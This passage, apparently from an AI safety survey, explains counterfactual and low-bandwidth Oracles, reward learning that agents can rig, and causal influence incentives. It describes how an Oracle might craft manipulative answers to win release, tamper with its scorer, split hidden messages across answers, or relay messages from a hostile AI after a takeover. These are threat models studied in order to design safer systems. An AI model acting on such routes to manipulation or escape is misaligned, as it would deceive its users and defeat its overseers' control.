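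All these repairs are ways to find a forecast that stays accurate after people read it. Armstrong replied to Fallenstein that it would be simpler to erase the answer at random on rare occasions and have the predictor maximise its accuracy only in those cases.

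## An Oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong called the device that would occasionally erase the tennis forecast a "scrubber". When it erases the forecast, the player keeps his usual chance of winning each match, so a forecast of ten losses earns 2.5 points on average and a forecast of ten wins earns 7.5. A predictor scored only when the forecast is erased therefore forecasts ten wins, and the player nearly always reads that forecast.

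In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to Oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions, and call the design a counterfactual Oracle. As a worst case, they assume that at least one of the answers available to the Oracle would get its users to release it, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. An Oracle that maximises reward would give that answer. The users could switch it off every time before reading anything, but then it would never earn a reward for its answers and would have no reason to make them accurate. The counterfactual Oracle has a reason because its answer is occasionally erased before anyone reads it, and it is scored only when that happens.

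### How the two branches work

Suppose the users want to know F, a company's profit next year, and the Oracle answers with a number o. A random event E, the erasure, then determines whether anyone reads the answer. E corresponds to X=0 in Armstrong's general recipe.

If E doesn't happen, the Oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and the users read the answer afterwards. If E happens, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits until the company reports its profit, and gives the Oracle a score S that depends on how close the answer was. With I_E equal to 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

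R = I_E · S(F, o).

S has to be a proper scoring rule, such as the negative squared error −(F − o)². To find the best answer, write m for E(F | E), the average profit over the cases with an erasure. (The E before a bracket stands for an expectation, and the E after the bar for the erasure.) The expected reward is then

P(E) · E[−(F − o)² | E] = −P(E) · [(o − m)² + Var(F | E)].

The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable the profit is in those cases. The Oracle can't change the variance or m, because nobody reads its answer, and it can't change P(E) either. It can only reduce (o − m)², which is zero when

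o = E(F | E).

So the Oracle does best by stating the profit it expects if nobody reads its answer. It no longer gains from writing the message that would get it released. If the users read that message, the Oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0, and if they don't, the message scores badly as a profit forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke state the result for a whole family of scoring rules,

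S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o),

where g is strictly convex, meaning that its curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch. The expected score, g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), is the height at m of the tangent drawn at o. No tangent is higher at m than the curve itself, and only the tangent drawn at m reaches the curve there. The best answer is therefore m again.

The choice of rule matters when the Oracle picks the event it will be scored on. Suppose the users ask which of three teams will win a league, and how likely that is, when the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Under S_g with g(o) = o², the expected scores for naming each team with its true probability are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the Oracle names the favourite. Under the negative squared error, they are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the Oracle would name the outsider, because it is easier to predict whether an unlikely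 team will win. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by using S_g with an increasing g.

### What the proof assumes

The Oracle must care only about the current episode. Users read most of its answers, so an Oracle that also valued later rewards could put the same manipulative message in every answer and wait for someone to act on it. When a commenter raised this possibility, Armstrong replied that the design relies on a reward for a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer.

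The Oracle must not be able to tamper with the automatic scoring. If it could alter the stored answer, the recorded profit or the score, it would have a reason to, and it would do so exactly when no person sees its output.

The Oracle must be unable to detect the erasure before it answers or to affect its probability, as with the event X in the general recipe. The negative squared error is never above 0, so an Oracle scored by it would gain by preventing erasures. With g(o) = o², an accurate answer usually earns a positive score, so the Oracle would gain by causing erasures.

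Finally, the scorer needs an outcome to compare the answer with. If the question is whether a new medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the erased answers are scored.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to forecasts. If nobody reads the forecast, company i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers do read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The Oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company in question, and it learned only from erased episodes.

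On erased episodes its error went to zero, but on read ones it did not. Company number 20, for example, earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast. The trained Oracle says 6, people read it, and the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A forecast p that stays correct after publication must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. The Oracle never moves towards that number, because it gets no feedback from the answers people read. Each company earns 30% more than its forecast. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error on read answers settles at about 19, however long training continues.

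This network could not have manipulated anyone, because it can only learn a number for each company. The experiment confirms what the reward makes a learner predict, but it does not test whether a more capable system would try to manipulate its users.

The answer of 6 describes a world in which nobody has read it. This is a drawback for an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit, but an advantage in the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, where an outbreak is certain unless social distancing prevents it, which it always does. A counterfactual Oracle forecasts an outbreak with a probability of 100%, and this warning leads policymakers to impose distancing, which prevents the outbreak and makes the forecast wrong.

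Training is slow because the Oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in 100 is erased, a thousand questions provide ten training cases. If each question is about a company chosen at random from the 26, it takes on average about 100 erasures, or about 10,000 questions, before every company has come up in training at least once. An erased answer also can't be scored until the outcome is known, which takes a year if the question is about next year's profit. Erasing answers more often would speed up training, but users would receive fewer answers.

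### Asking again after an erasure

A user who loses an important answer to erasure will want to ask another Oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first Oracle may expect it. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second Oracles' answers, the first Oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of the second Oracle's answer. The users wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if nobody reads either answer.

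Suppose that if the first Oracle's answer about company number 20 were erased, the users would ask a second Oracle, and would give up if that answer were erased too. The second Oracle says 6. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the first Oracle expects a profit of 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782 when its own answer is erased, so it gives that number. Now suppose that the users ask again until an answer gets through, and that the Oracle can't tell one attempt from another. Its answer a must then equal the profit after people have read a, so a = 4.2 + 0.6a and the Oracle says 10.5, the same answer it would give if no answers were ever erased.

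*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, points out that users might repeat an erased question without noticing, either by rewording it or by asking a related question whose answer reveals the erased answer. A commenter suggested making the Oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that the Oracle would then be predicting a very improbable world with very frustrated users. With a 1% erasure rate, three answers in a row are erased one time in a million. He preferred to discourage people from asking again.

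A commenter on Armstrong's original suggestion had already noticed that it works only if people behave sensibly when they receive a blank forecast. To fix this, the commenter proposed a chain of Oracles in which Oracle 0 says nothing and each later Oracle predicts what would happen if the one before it had answered instead.

| Oracle | Answer it assumes people read | Its own answer | Profit if people read its answer |
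|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 6 |
| 1 | None | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 9.53 |

Users would usually get Oracle 3's answer. Occasionally, a random draw would give them an answer from lower in the chain, so that each Oracle's assumption sometimes comes true. In most of those cases, users would get a slightly cruder forecast instead of no answer. Each Oracle would still predict an outcome that its own answer can't affect.

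Each further link brings the answer closer to 10.5. The commenter advised against an endless chain because, when there are several fixed points, it is hard to know which one the chain would reach. In the newspaper example, suppose a bank run would have a 65% probability if nobody read a forecast. An endless chain would lead to a forecast of 90%, but Oracle 3's forecast would be only about 67%.

### Other people's Oracles

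Two Oracles can spoil each other's answers even if each is asked only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual Oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but it expects people to see the other Oracle's answer.

Suppose two Oracles forecast the profit of company number 20 in this way, and that one published forecast is enough to move investors. If they answer a and b, then, leaving aside the rare cases in which both answers disappear,

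a = 4.2 + 0.6b and b = 4.2 + 0.6a.

Both therefore say 10.5. The owners could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that both answers always disappear together. That would require competitors, and everyone else who builds a similar Oracle, to cooperate.

One could instead ask an Oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would have the same question and might well build another Oracle to answer it. A world with no Oracles at all would be very different from ours, and it is hard to say what counts as an Oracle, since people and existing computer systems also make predictions that move markets. Nobody can occasionally create such a world to collect training data, as they can with an erasure. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the Oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities, which amounts to starting the chain with a crude forecast instead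 of none.

### Limiting the answer instead of hiding it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, lets people read every answer. It chooses from a short list of answers that its users consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". If asked which of 11 stocks will do best next week, the Oracle could earn 1 point for naming the best, 0.9 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst.

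The Oracle's answer can still push up the price of the stock it names, so the design suits only questions whose best answer stays the same once people have read it. The Oracle's reward must also be limited to one episode. Otherwise, the Oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two Oracles could also split such a message between them. If each supplies one of 32 messages (five bits), their combined answer is one of 1,024, and the users may not have checked all of those, so they have to verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

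### Erasure as a way to choose training data

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the counterfactual Oracle as a form of ordinary supervised learning. In supervised learning, a system produces an answer, and training adjusts the system to reduce the difference between that answer and the correct answer, called the label. Each erased episode is a training case, with the actual outcome as its label. Episodes in which someone reads the answer are ordinary use, and the system learns nothing from them.

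Developers usually collect labelled data, train a system and then deploy it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano discusses two weaknesses of this procedure: the world changes after training, and the data may contain accidental patterns that don't hold later. Random erasure continues to supply training cases while people use the system, and those cases are chosen only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, they can't differ noticeably from the rest, so Christiano argues that a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

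This argument barely covers rare failures. If an Oracle gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 questions, and one answer in 100 is hidden from users and scored, the failure turns up in training about once in a million questions. By then, users will have read about a hundred harmful answers. Wei Dai also noted that an Oracle might perform very badly while adjusting to a change in the world, and he disputed Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs were "both safe and useful".

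### Does training produce an Oracle that ignores its influence?

The proof applies to an Oracle that maximises R, but training may not produce one. Alex Turner, commenting on Wei Dai's post, objected that a physical device calculates the score and a capable system might look for ways to tamper with it. Wei Dai had considered this risk small because the device only has to measure the distance between an answer and a label, but the discussion led him to revise his view.

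Suppose three networks all output 6 for company number 20 in every erased episode. One just estimates the profit. Another aims for a high recorded score, and would alter the scorer if it found a way. A third aims for a small gap between its answer and the profit, and would bankrupt the company if that made the profit easier to predict. All three get the same score as long as they have no opportunity to interfere, so training can't distinguish them. Wei Dai concluded that the design needs "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to be accurate while pretending it can't influence the outcome, even when it can.

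Rubi and Johannes call a system "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. They think this would be ideal for safety, but they don't expect it to arise by default and know of no way to train for it. A system that predicts an imaginary world isn't necessarily consequence-blind. In their example, someone who is asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer that impresses their friends. Similarly, an Oracle might understand that E(F | E) is about a world where nobody reads its answer, and still choose the answer for its effect on people who do read it.

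Training does discourage this when it makes the answers less accurate, since any answer might be a training case. But an Oracle that looks beyond the current episode might accept less accuracy now to get easier questions later. An Oracle that maximised its total accuracy would have a reason to attract a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would have a reason to keep people from asking questions at all.

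Whether training produces such an Oracle depends partly on the method. Ofer, a commenter, described a method that keeps a network unchanged after a success and replaces it with a random one after a failure. Each network lasts only until it fails, so the method favours networks that secure their own later successes. Another commenter replied that most methods in use converge, at least roughly, to maximising the reward within each episode. A third worried that systems that look further ahead might be simpler, and so might emerge even if nothing in training rewards them. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that training makes a system focus on the current episode, but say that existing methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it.

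They do see a reason to expect honest reports. A system that calculates the probabilities and states them is simpler than one that also calculates which statement would score highest, and the two behave identically in training.

An Oracle that cares only about the current episode may still have a reason to manipulate people if it treats its own choices as evidence of what similar Oracles chose. A commenter on Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper imagined an Oracle that considers giving a manipulative answer and infers that earlier Oracles like it probably did the same. One of those Oracles might already have escaped and taken power, and might free this one just before its shutdown. Giving the manipulative answer wouldn't cause any of this, but would make it seem more likely to the Oracle.

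### Forecasting what other AIs will write

Erasing an answer removes only that answer's influence on the future, not the influence of other AIs. In a contest for useful questions to ask an Oracle, one entrant proposed that the users commit to waiting a week if the answer is erased, then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The Oracle would predict that message, which might contain research papers or the locations of disasters. The entrant then argued against using such Oracles at all, because a hostile AI that took control during that week could write the message itself, and the Oracle would deliver it before the takeover.

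Suppose the message is due in a year, and there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will control what goes into it by then. If the Oracle draws its answer at random from the messages it considers possible, there is a 1% chance that today's users will read one from that AI. If they ask for 100 separate draws, the chance of reading at least one rises to 63%. This risk exists even though the Oracle has no hostile aims and is only predicting accurately. Questions about the near future reduce the risk, but chains of Oracles that each predict the next one's answer could carry a message back from much further ahead. The entrant therefore suggested that nobody use an Oracle while its predictions could reach into a period when another Oracle is in use. This would require worldwide coordination.

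Wei Dai described a similar danger in the scoring. If the Oracle expects a hostile AI or government to take over its reward signal, its best answer may be whatever that party would reward. This can happen even if the Oracle doesn't tamper with anything. The Oracle also has no reason to warn of a disaster that would destroy the scorer, since it would get no reward for being right.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the concern to large language models, which it treats as predictors of what text or other data will appear in the world. A user who asks such a model for the result of a long research project might unknowingly get its prediction of what a malign AI would write. The paper recommends steering the model towards predicting people who work without AIs. However, users can only give the model observations, not facts. If they supply a news report that nobody has built an advanced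 AI, the model might conclude that the report is false.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper suggests asking it for predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. An election forecast would then leave out the forecast's own effect on voters. Another copy of the system could withhold the forecast if publishing it would still influence the election. This method doesn't require erasing any answers, but users can't check the predictions against the world they describe, because that world never occurs.

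The predictor in the 2026 design, which could compare possible forecasts of a bank run, does take its own effects into account. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention in Pearl's sense, so for company number 20 the predictor would estimate a profit of 4.2 + 0.6p if the users published a forecast of p. The system can also decline to publish a prediction, and one could in principle ask what would happen then. The predictor would estimate 6, as the counterfactual Oracle does, but nobody would have to erase an answer.

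Training provides the safeguard because it uses a fixed dataset and never rewards those effects. The developers may add later outcomes to the data, but only for a new training run. That run could use the 990 cases in every thousand that the counterfactual Oracle ignores, though these are harder to interpret. If the published forecast for company number 20 is always 6, the records show a profit of 7.8 each time, but not how much of it the forecast caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Random erasures would also help, as a control group does in a drug trial.

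They also give a formal test for whether a predictor favours some futures over others. If two sets of future events mirror each other and were equally likely under the predictor's initial assumptions, then swapping them while leaving the past unchanged must swap the predictor's forecasts in the same way.

In their example, a marker moves along a number line one step at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range makes itself true, so they are all equally accurate. A predictor could steer the marker towards 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. This predictor fails the test. If the forecast at 5 is a 3/4 chance of a step to the right, the test requires the forecast at −5 to be a 3/4 chance of a step to the left, but this predictor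 forecasts a 3/4 chance of a step to the right at both positions. A predictor that steers the marker towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the condition is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the doubt about what training produces by bounding the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, multiplied by the most that training can multiply that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times as common, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that the share is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training shouldn't increase it much, because it never rewards consequences. Somebody would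 have to check both claims for an actual system. The bound also covers only one predictor at a time, and they leave several interacting predictors to future work.

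## A reward that depends on what people would have chosen

A designer can erase an Oracle's answer before anyone reads it, but most actions, such as a robot giving someone a wristband, are harder to undo. For agents that take such actions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest calculating what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, instead of occasionally making it happen.

### A robot that hands out wristbands

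Their example is a robot at a concert venue that may serve alcohol only to adults. At the door, the robot can give an attendee a wristband marked "18 AND OVER", withhold it, or ask for ID and give a wristband only to an adult. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the attendee's ID and corrects any mistake. Later the same robot works at the bar. Half of the attendees are adults, and two thirds of attendees appear to be in their actual age group.

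The robot has one reward for its work at the door and one for its work at the bar:

R_a = −I_p − I_i

R_d = I_d · (2I_w − 1).

I_p is 1 if a human finds a mistake, and I_i is 1 if the robot asks for ID, which annoys people. I_d is 1 if the attendee gets a drink, and I_w is 1 if the attendee has a wristband. The robot earns a point for serving an attendee with a wristband and loses a point for serving one without.

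With R_a alone, the robot gives wristbands to the people who look like adults. It is wrong about a third of them, but a human catches only one mistake in a hundred, so trusting appearances loses 1/300 of a point on average, while asking for ID always loses a whole point.

With both rewards, the robot also wants customers for the bar. If it judges people by their looks, half of them end up with wristbands, and it can expect

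−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300, or about 0.5.

If it gives everybody a wristband, a human takes one away from one attendee in 200. The robot then loses a point and sells no drink, but it earns a point from everybody else:

(1/200) × (−1) + (199/200) × 1 = 0.99.

So everybody gets a wristband. Among 1,000 attendees, 500 are minors, and the robot now serves 495 of them instead of 165.

### What would have happened under a default policy

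Having a wristband is a biasable event because the robot decides who gets one. The policy counterfactual replaces it with the event that the attendee *would have had* a wristband if the robot had followed a fixed default policy, π₀.

Let X be the event "has a wristband", and let s be the starting state, which here is the attendee's true age group. The designer first calculates how likely X would be if the robot followed the default from each starting state:

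I_X(π₀, s) = Σ μ(h_n | s, π₀) · I_X(h_n).

The sum runs over complete histories, and μ gives their probabilities. The designer then averages over the starting states, weighting each by its probability given what has actually happened, h:

I_Y(h) = Σ μ(s | h) · I_X(π₀, s).

This defines the new event, Y. Suppose the default is to ask everybody for ID. Every adult would then have a wristband and no minor would, so I_Y(h) is the probability that the attendee is an adult, given everything the robot has seen.

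Y is unbiasable because neither factor in the sum depends on what the robot does next. The number I_X(π₀, s) comes from the default policy, not from the robot's own. The other factor, μ(s | h), is the probability of a fact about the past. The robot may learn more about that fact but can't change it, so the probabilities it expects to hold later must average out to the one it holds now. For any policy π,

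I_Y^π(h) = Σ μ(h_n | h, π) · I_Y(h_n) = Σ μ(s | h) · I_X(π₀, s),

and the right-hand side doesn't contain π.

For example, an attendee who looks like an adult has a 2/3 probability of being one. If the robot gives this attendee a wristband, there is a 1/300 chance that a human takes it away, which reveals that the attendee is a minor and lowers the probability to 0. Otherwise the probability rises slightly, to 200/299. The average is 299/300 × 200/299 = 2/3. If the robot asks for ID instead, the probability has a 2/3 chance of becoming 1 and a 1/3 chance of becoming 0, which also averages 2/3.

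The reward at the bar is now I_d · (2I_Y − 1), so serving a drink has a positive expected reward only if the attendee is probably an adult. A robot that judges people by their looks at both the door and the bar has an expected reward of 50/300 of a point. If it gives everybody a wristband, its expected reward falls to 49/300, because the extra wristbands bring penalties and no longer create customers. It therefore goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look like adults. It still serves 165 minors in every 500 because it judges them by their looks, but it no longer has a reason to increase that number.

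### Choosing the default

Asking everybody for ID would be a poor way to run the venue, because the robot would lose a point for every attendee. But the robot never has to follow this default. The default matters because of what it would reveal about each attendee. The designer could instead have chosen a default in which the robot is inactive and never gives anybody a wristband, or one in which it gives everybody a wristband.

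| Default policy | Chance that an adult would have a wristband | Chance that a minor would | Whom the robot serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everybody | 0.01 | 0 | Nobody |
| Ask everybody for ID | 1 | 0 | Probable adults |
| Give one to everybody | 1 | 0.99 | Everybody |

With the inactive default, an adult would have a wristband only after a human check, so serving even someone who is certainly an adult earns 2 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.98. All three defaults make Y unbiasable and give the robot no reason to manipulate the event, but only one makes the robot useful.

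An inactive default works better when people would make the choice without the agent's help, such as which note to put in the envelope, but badly when the choice is a response to the agent. For example, people would rarely shut down an idle machine, which was jessicata's objection to stratified indifference. A default that only asks questions avoids this problem, but somebody has to specify which questions it asks, whom it asks and what counts as an answer.

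### Whose wristband counts

A wristband no longer determines whether the robot serves someone. Suppose a supervisor notices that an adult has had too much to drink and cuts off his wristband. The robot is still sure that he is an adult and would have received a wristband at the door, so it keeps serving him. The designer would not fix this by extending the model so that the starting state also covers how people react to alcohol and Y covers the whole evening, if the default robot only checks IDs and never serves anybody. With that default, the man would have stayed sober and kept his wristband, so the real robot would still serve him.

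Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limitation. They recommend the policy counterfactual when there is a suitable default, but not when people want to use X to control the agent in the actual world. For that they use the causal counterfactual, with its two rare events. In the wristband example, the robot's reward for drinks counts only in the one case in a hundred where a human checks the ID. In those cases the wristband ends up correct whatever the robot did, so giving wristbands to minors gains it no customers. The robot can't always tell whether a human has checked, so it follows the wristbands it sees, which lets the supervisor control it with the scissors.

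### A hidden state that no observation can settle

The policy counterfactual also relies on a model of how the starting state would have affected a different course of events. Two models can make the same predictions about everything an agent will ever observe and still differ on that effect.

Suppose the robot should open whichever bar, east or west, the manager would have chosen if it had said nothing. It doesn't know her choice, so it asks her. She is equally likely to be in a steady or a contrary mood, and the robot can't observe which. In a steady mood she chooses the same bar whether or not the robot asks, but in a contrary mood she responds to the question by choosing the bar she wouldn't have chosen if the robot had said nothing.

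| Mood | Choice if asked | Choice if not asked, steady manager | Choice if not asked, contrary manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | East | East | West |
| Second | West | West | East |

The robot asks, and she says east, so she must be in the first mood. If the robot models her as a steady manager, the probability that she would have chosen east unasked is 1, so the robot opens the east bar. If it models her as a contrary manager, that probability is 0, so the robot opens the west bar.

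Watching the manager for longer won't show the robot whether she is steady or contrary, because either way she chooses east on half of the mornings when it asks and half of the mornings when it doesn't. To tell the difference, the robot would have to both ask and keep quiet on the same morning. A third model, in which she makes a fresh random choice in each case, also fits everything the robot can see, and gives a probability of one half.

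Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, made this distinction precise. (A POMDP is a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment.) Two environments are *equivalent* if a single agent can't tell them apart by anything it does or sees. They are *counterfactually equivalent* if several agents couldn't tell them apart either, even if they shared an environment and chance turned out the same way for each. Two such robots could tell the managers apart if one asked and the other kept quiet, because a steady manager would always give them the same answer and a contrary one would always give them different answers.

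Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every environment is counterfactually equivalent to one in which only the starting state is random and everything afterwards is deterministic. The general construction can be enormous. It turns a small example with five states into an environment with 488,281,250 states, although eight would be enough. But a designer who already knows how the manager would have behaved in each case can always describe that behaviour in this form. The designer can't use the theorem to find out whether the manager is steady or contrary.

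The counterfactual probability depends on whether the model puts chance in the starting state or in later events. Suppose the default is to give everybody a wristband. The robot gives one to a minor, and a human takes it away. The robot has done what the default would have done, and the minor has no wristband. But if the starting state contains only the attendee's age, the formula gives a probability of 0.99 that the minor would have had one, because it treats the human check as a fresh random event. If the starting state also includes whether a human will check this attendee, the probability is 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the designer to use any model that is equivalent for the agent. Every such model gives an unbiasable event, but the event can differ between models.

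Researchers who evaluate decision rules from past records face the same problem. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) considers how recorded episodes would have gone under a different policy. When outcomes involve chance, several causal models predict the same effects for every intervention but different counterfactual outcomes for individual episodes. The paper selects one model by making further assumptions about how outcomes arise. A designer who uses a policy counterfactual must also make such assumptions. If they are wrong, the robot still has no reason to manipulate the manager, but it may open the wrong bar.

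### Learning a goal by asking

In these examples, the designer knows the possible rewards, and only the event that determines which one applies is uncertain. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, the source of the chess and envelope examples, covers the general case of an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it.

For every complete history, a learning process gives the probability that each reward function R is the right one. Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities gives a single function,

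A(h_n) = Σ P(R | h_n) · R.

Armstrong and colleagues call the process *unriggable* if the expected value of A, given any history so far, is the same under every policy. This is the counterpart for learning of an unbiasable event. It has the stronger property from the envelope example, *uninfluenceable*, if the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment, W. There must then be probabilities P(R | W) such that

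P(R | h_n) = Σ P(R | W) · P(W | h_n).

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding is worth 10 points if the goal is to be a banker and 1 point if it is to be a doctor. Whether the child can exploit the process depends on what the parents would say.

If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father is sure to say "doctor", the process is riggable because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

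If the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know which goal they will agree on, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals which goal was already right.

If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but it is not uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. For the process to be uninfluenceable, the facts about this family would have to make both answers right, which is impossible.

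### What riggable and unriggable agents do

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever the child's goal is. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet a child already committed to either banking or medicine would have scored a point more by asking the father.

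Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than some alternative for every reward function it might learn. They also prove that if a process is riggable, replacing its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, can make the agent choose such a policy. The flaw is therefore in the learning process, even if a particular set of rewards hides it.

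Another theorem connects the two properties. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the child with the coin-toss parents, the matching process assigns these goals:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Goal in the matching process |
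|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in either of the first two rows, and the average of those rows' reward functions is the banker's reward function. The matching process is uninfluenceable, but no parent wants a child who is rewarded for failing at medicine. Since the averages agree, the child also behaves as before. Similarly, the chess player who swaps the rewards and loses on purpose has a matching uninfluenceable process and goes on losing. The theorem therefore doesn't make an unriggable process safe. The designer also needs to know that the facts the process responds to are the ones people care about.

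The counterfactual repair again starts from a default policy. For each environment, the designer works out which reward function the agent would have learned by following that policy. That function depends only on the environment, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable even if the original was influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the original and repaired processes on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. A banker gets 10 points for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 point for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 points. An agent that asks neither parent gives each career a weight of one half. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the repaired agent's goal is whichever career she would name.

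| Parents' answers | What the original agent does | Points by its own reckoning | Points for the mother's choice | Repaired agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Takes the money and asks nobody | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
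| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the original agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only the actual answer changes its reward. In the second row, it knows both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them. In the third row, it asks the father only because he is closer.

The repaired agent never does worse, but this is partly true by construction, because the comparison uses that agent's own goal as the standard. If the father were the better judge, the agent would still go to the mother and obey her. The experiment illustrates how the original process goes wrong, but not how to find a good default.

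The paper acknowledges that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. The supervisor with the scissors has the same problem, because the more firmly the reward depends on what would have happened, the less people can change it by what they do now. The paper raises the possibility of "almost unriggable" processes that would be easier to specify and modify.

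### Influence as a means and as a side effect

A causal influence diagram shows where an agent can gain by influencing people. It has a node for each decision, source of utility and other relevant quantity, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes two kinds of incentive in such diagrams. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it can gain utility by influencing it. An *impact incentive* also covers influence that is a side effect of the agent's best plan. One can often rule out an incentive from the arrows alone.

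A news feed that earns a point for every click may gain by changing a reader's opinions, because the articles it chooses affect her opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on. The designer can instead reward the feed for the clicks it would get if her opinions had stayed as they were. The feed would still affect her opinions, but those changes would not affect its reward.

Suppose the feed can show ten sober articles or ten alarming ones, and alarming articles make readers more fearful and so more likely to click.

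| Reader and articles | Clicks predicted from original opinions | Actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm reader, sober articles | 5 | 5 |
| Calm reader, alarming articles | 4 | 8 |
| Worried reader, sober articles | 5 | 5 |
| Worried reader, alarming articles | 6 | 9 |

A feed rewarded for actual clicks shows both readers the alarming articles. A feed rewarded for predicted clicks shows the calm reader sober articles, as the designer hoped, but it shows the worried reader alarming ones because they suit the opinions she already has. These articles make her more worried, so the feed changes her opinions even though it has no control incentive over them. If the designer measures her opinions again next month, her new fears will count as her original opinions, and the feed may show her even more alarming articles.

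An agent can also regain influence over its reward through a quantity that the designer didn't hold fixed. Suppose a feed earns commission on burglar alarms, and the designer calculates its reward as if the reader's fear of burglary had stayed at its original level, but lets her knowledge of local crime vary. Reports of burglaries increase both. The feed is still rewarded for showing her those reports, because knowing more about local crime makes her more likely to buy an alarm, and she becomes as frightened as if the feed were rewarded for frightening her. The designer could hold her knowledge fixed too, but articles can sell alarms in many other ways. If the designer blocked them all, the feed's choice of articles would no longer affect its reward.

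The designer also needs to know the reader's original opinions. Most of the data come from people who have used the feed for years, and the designer can't observe what a particular reader would have clicked on without it. The designer could learn from each new user's first article alone, but would then have to discard most of the data.

### Language models trained on users' approval

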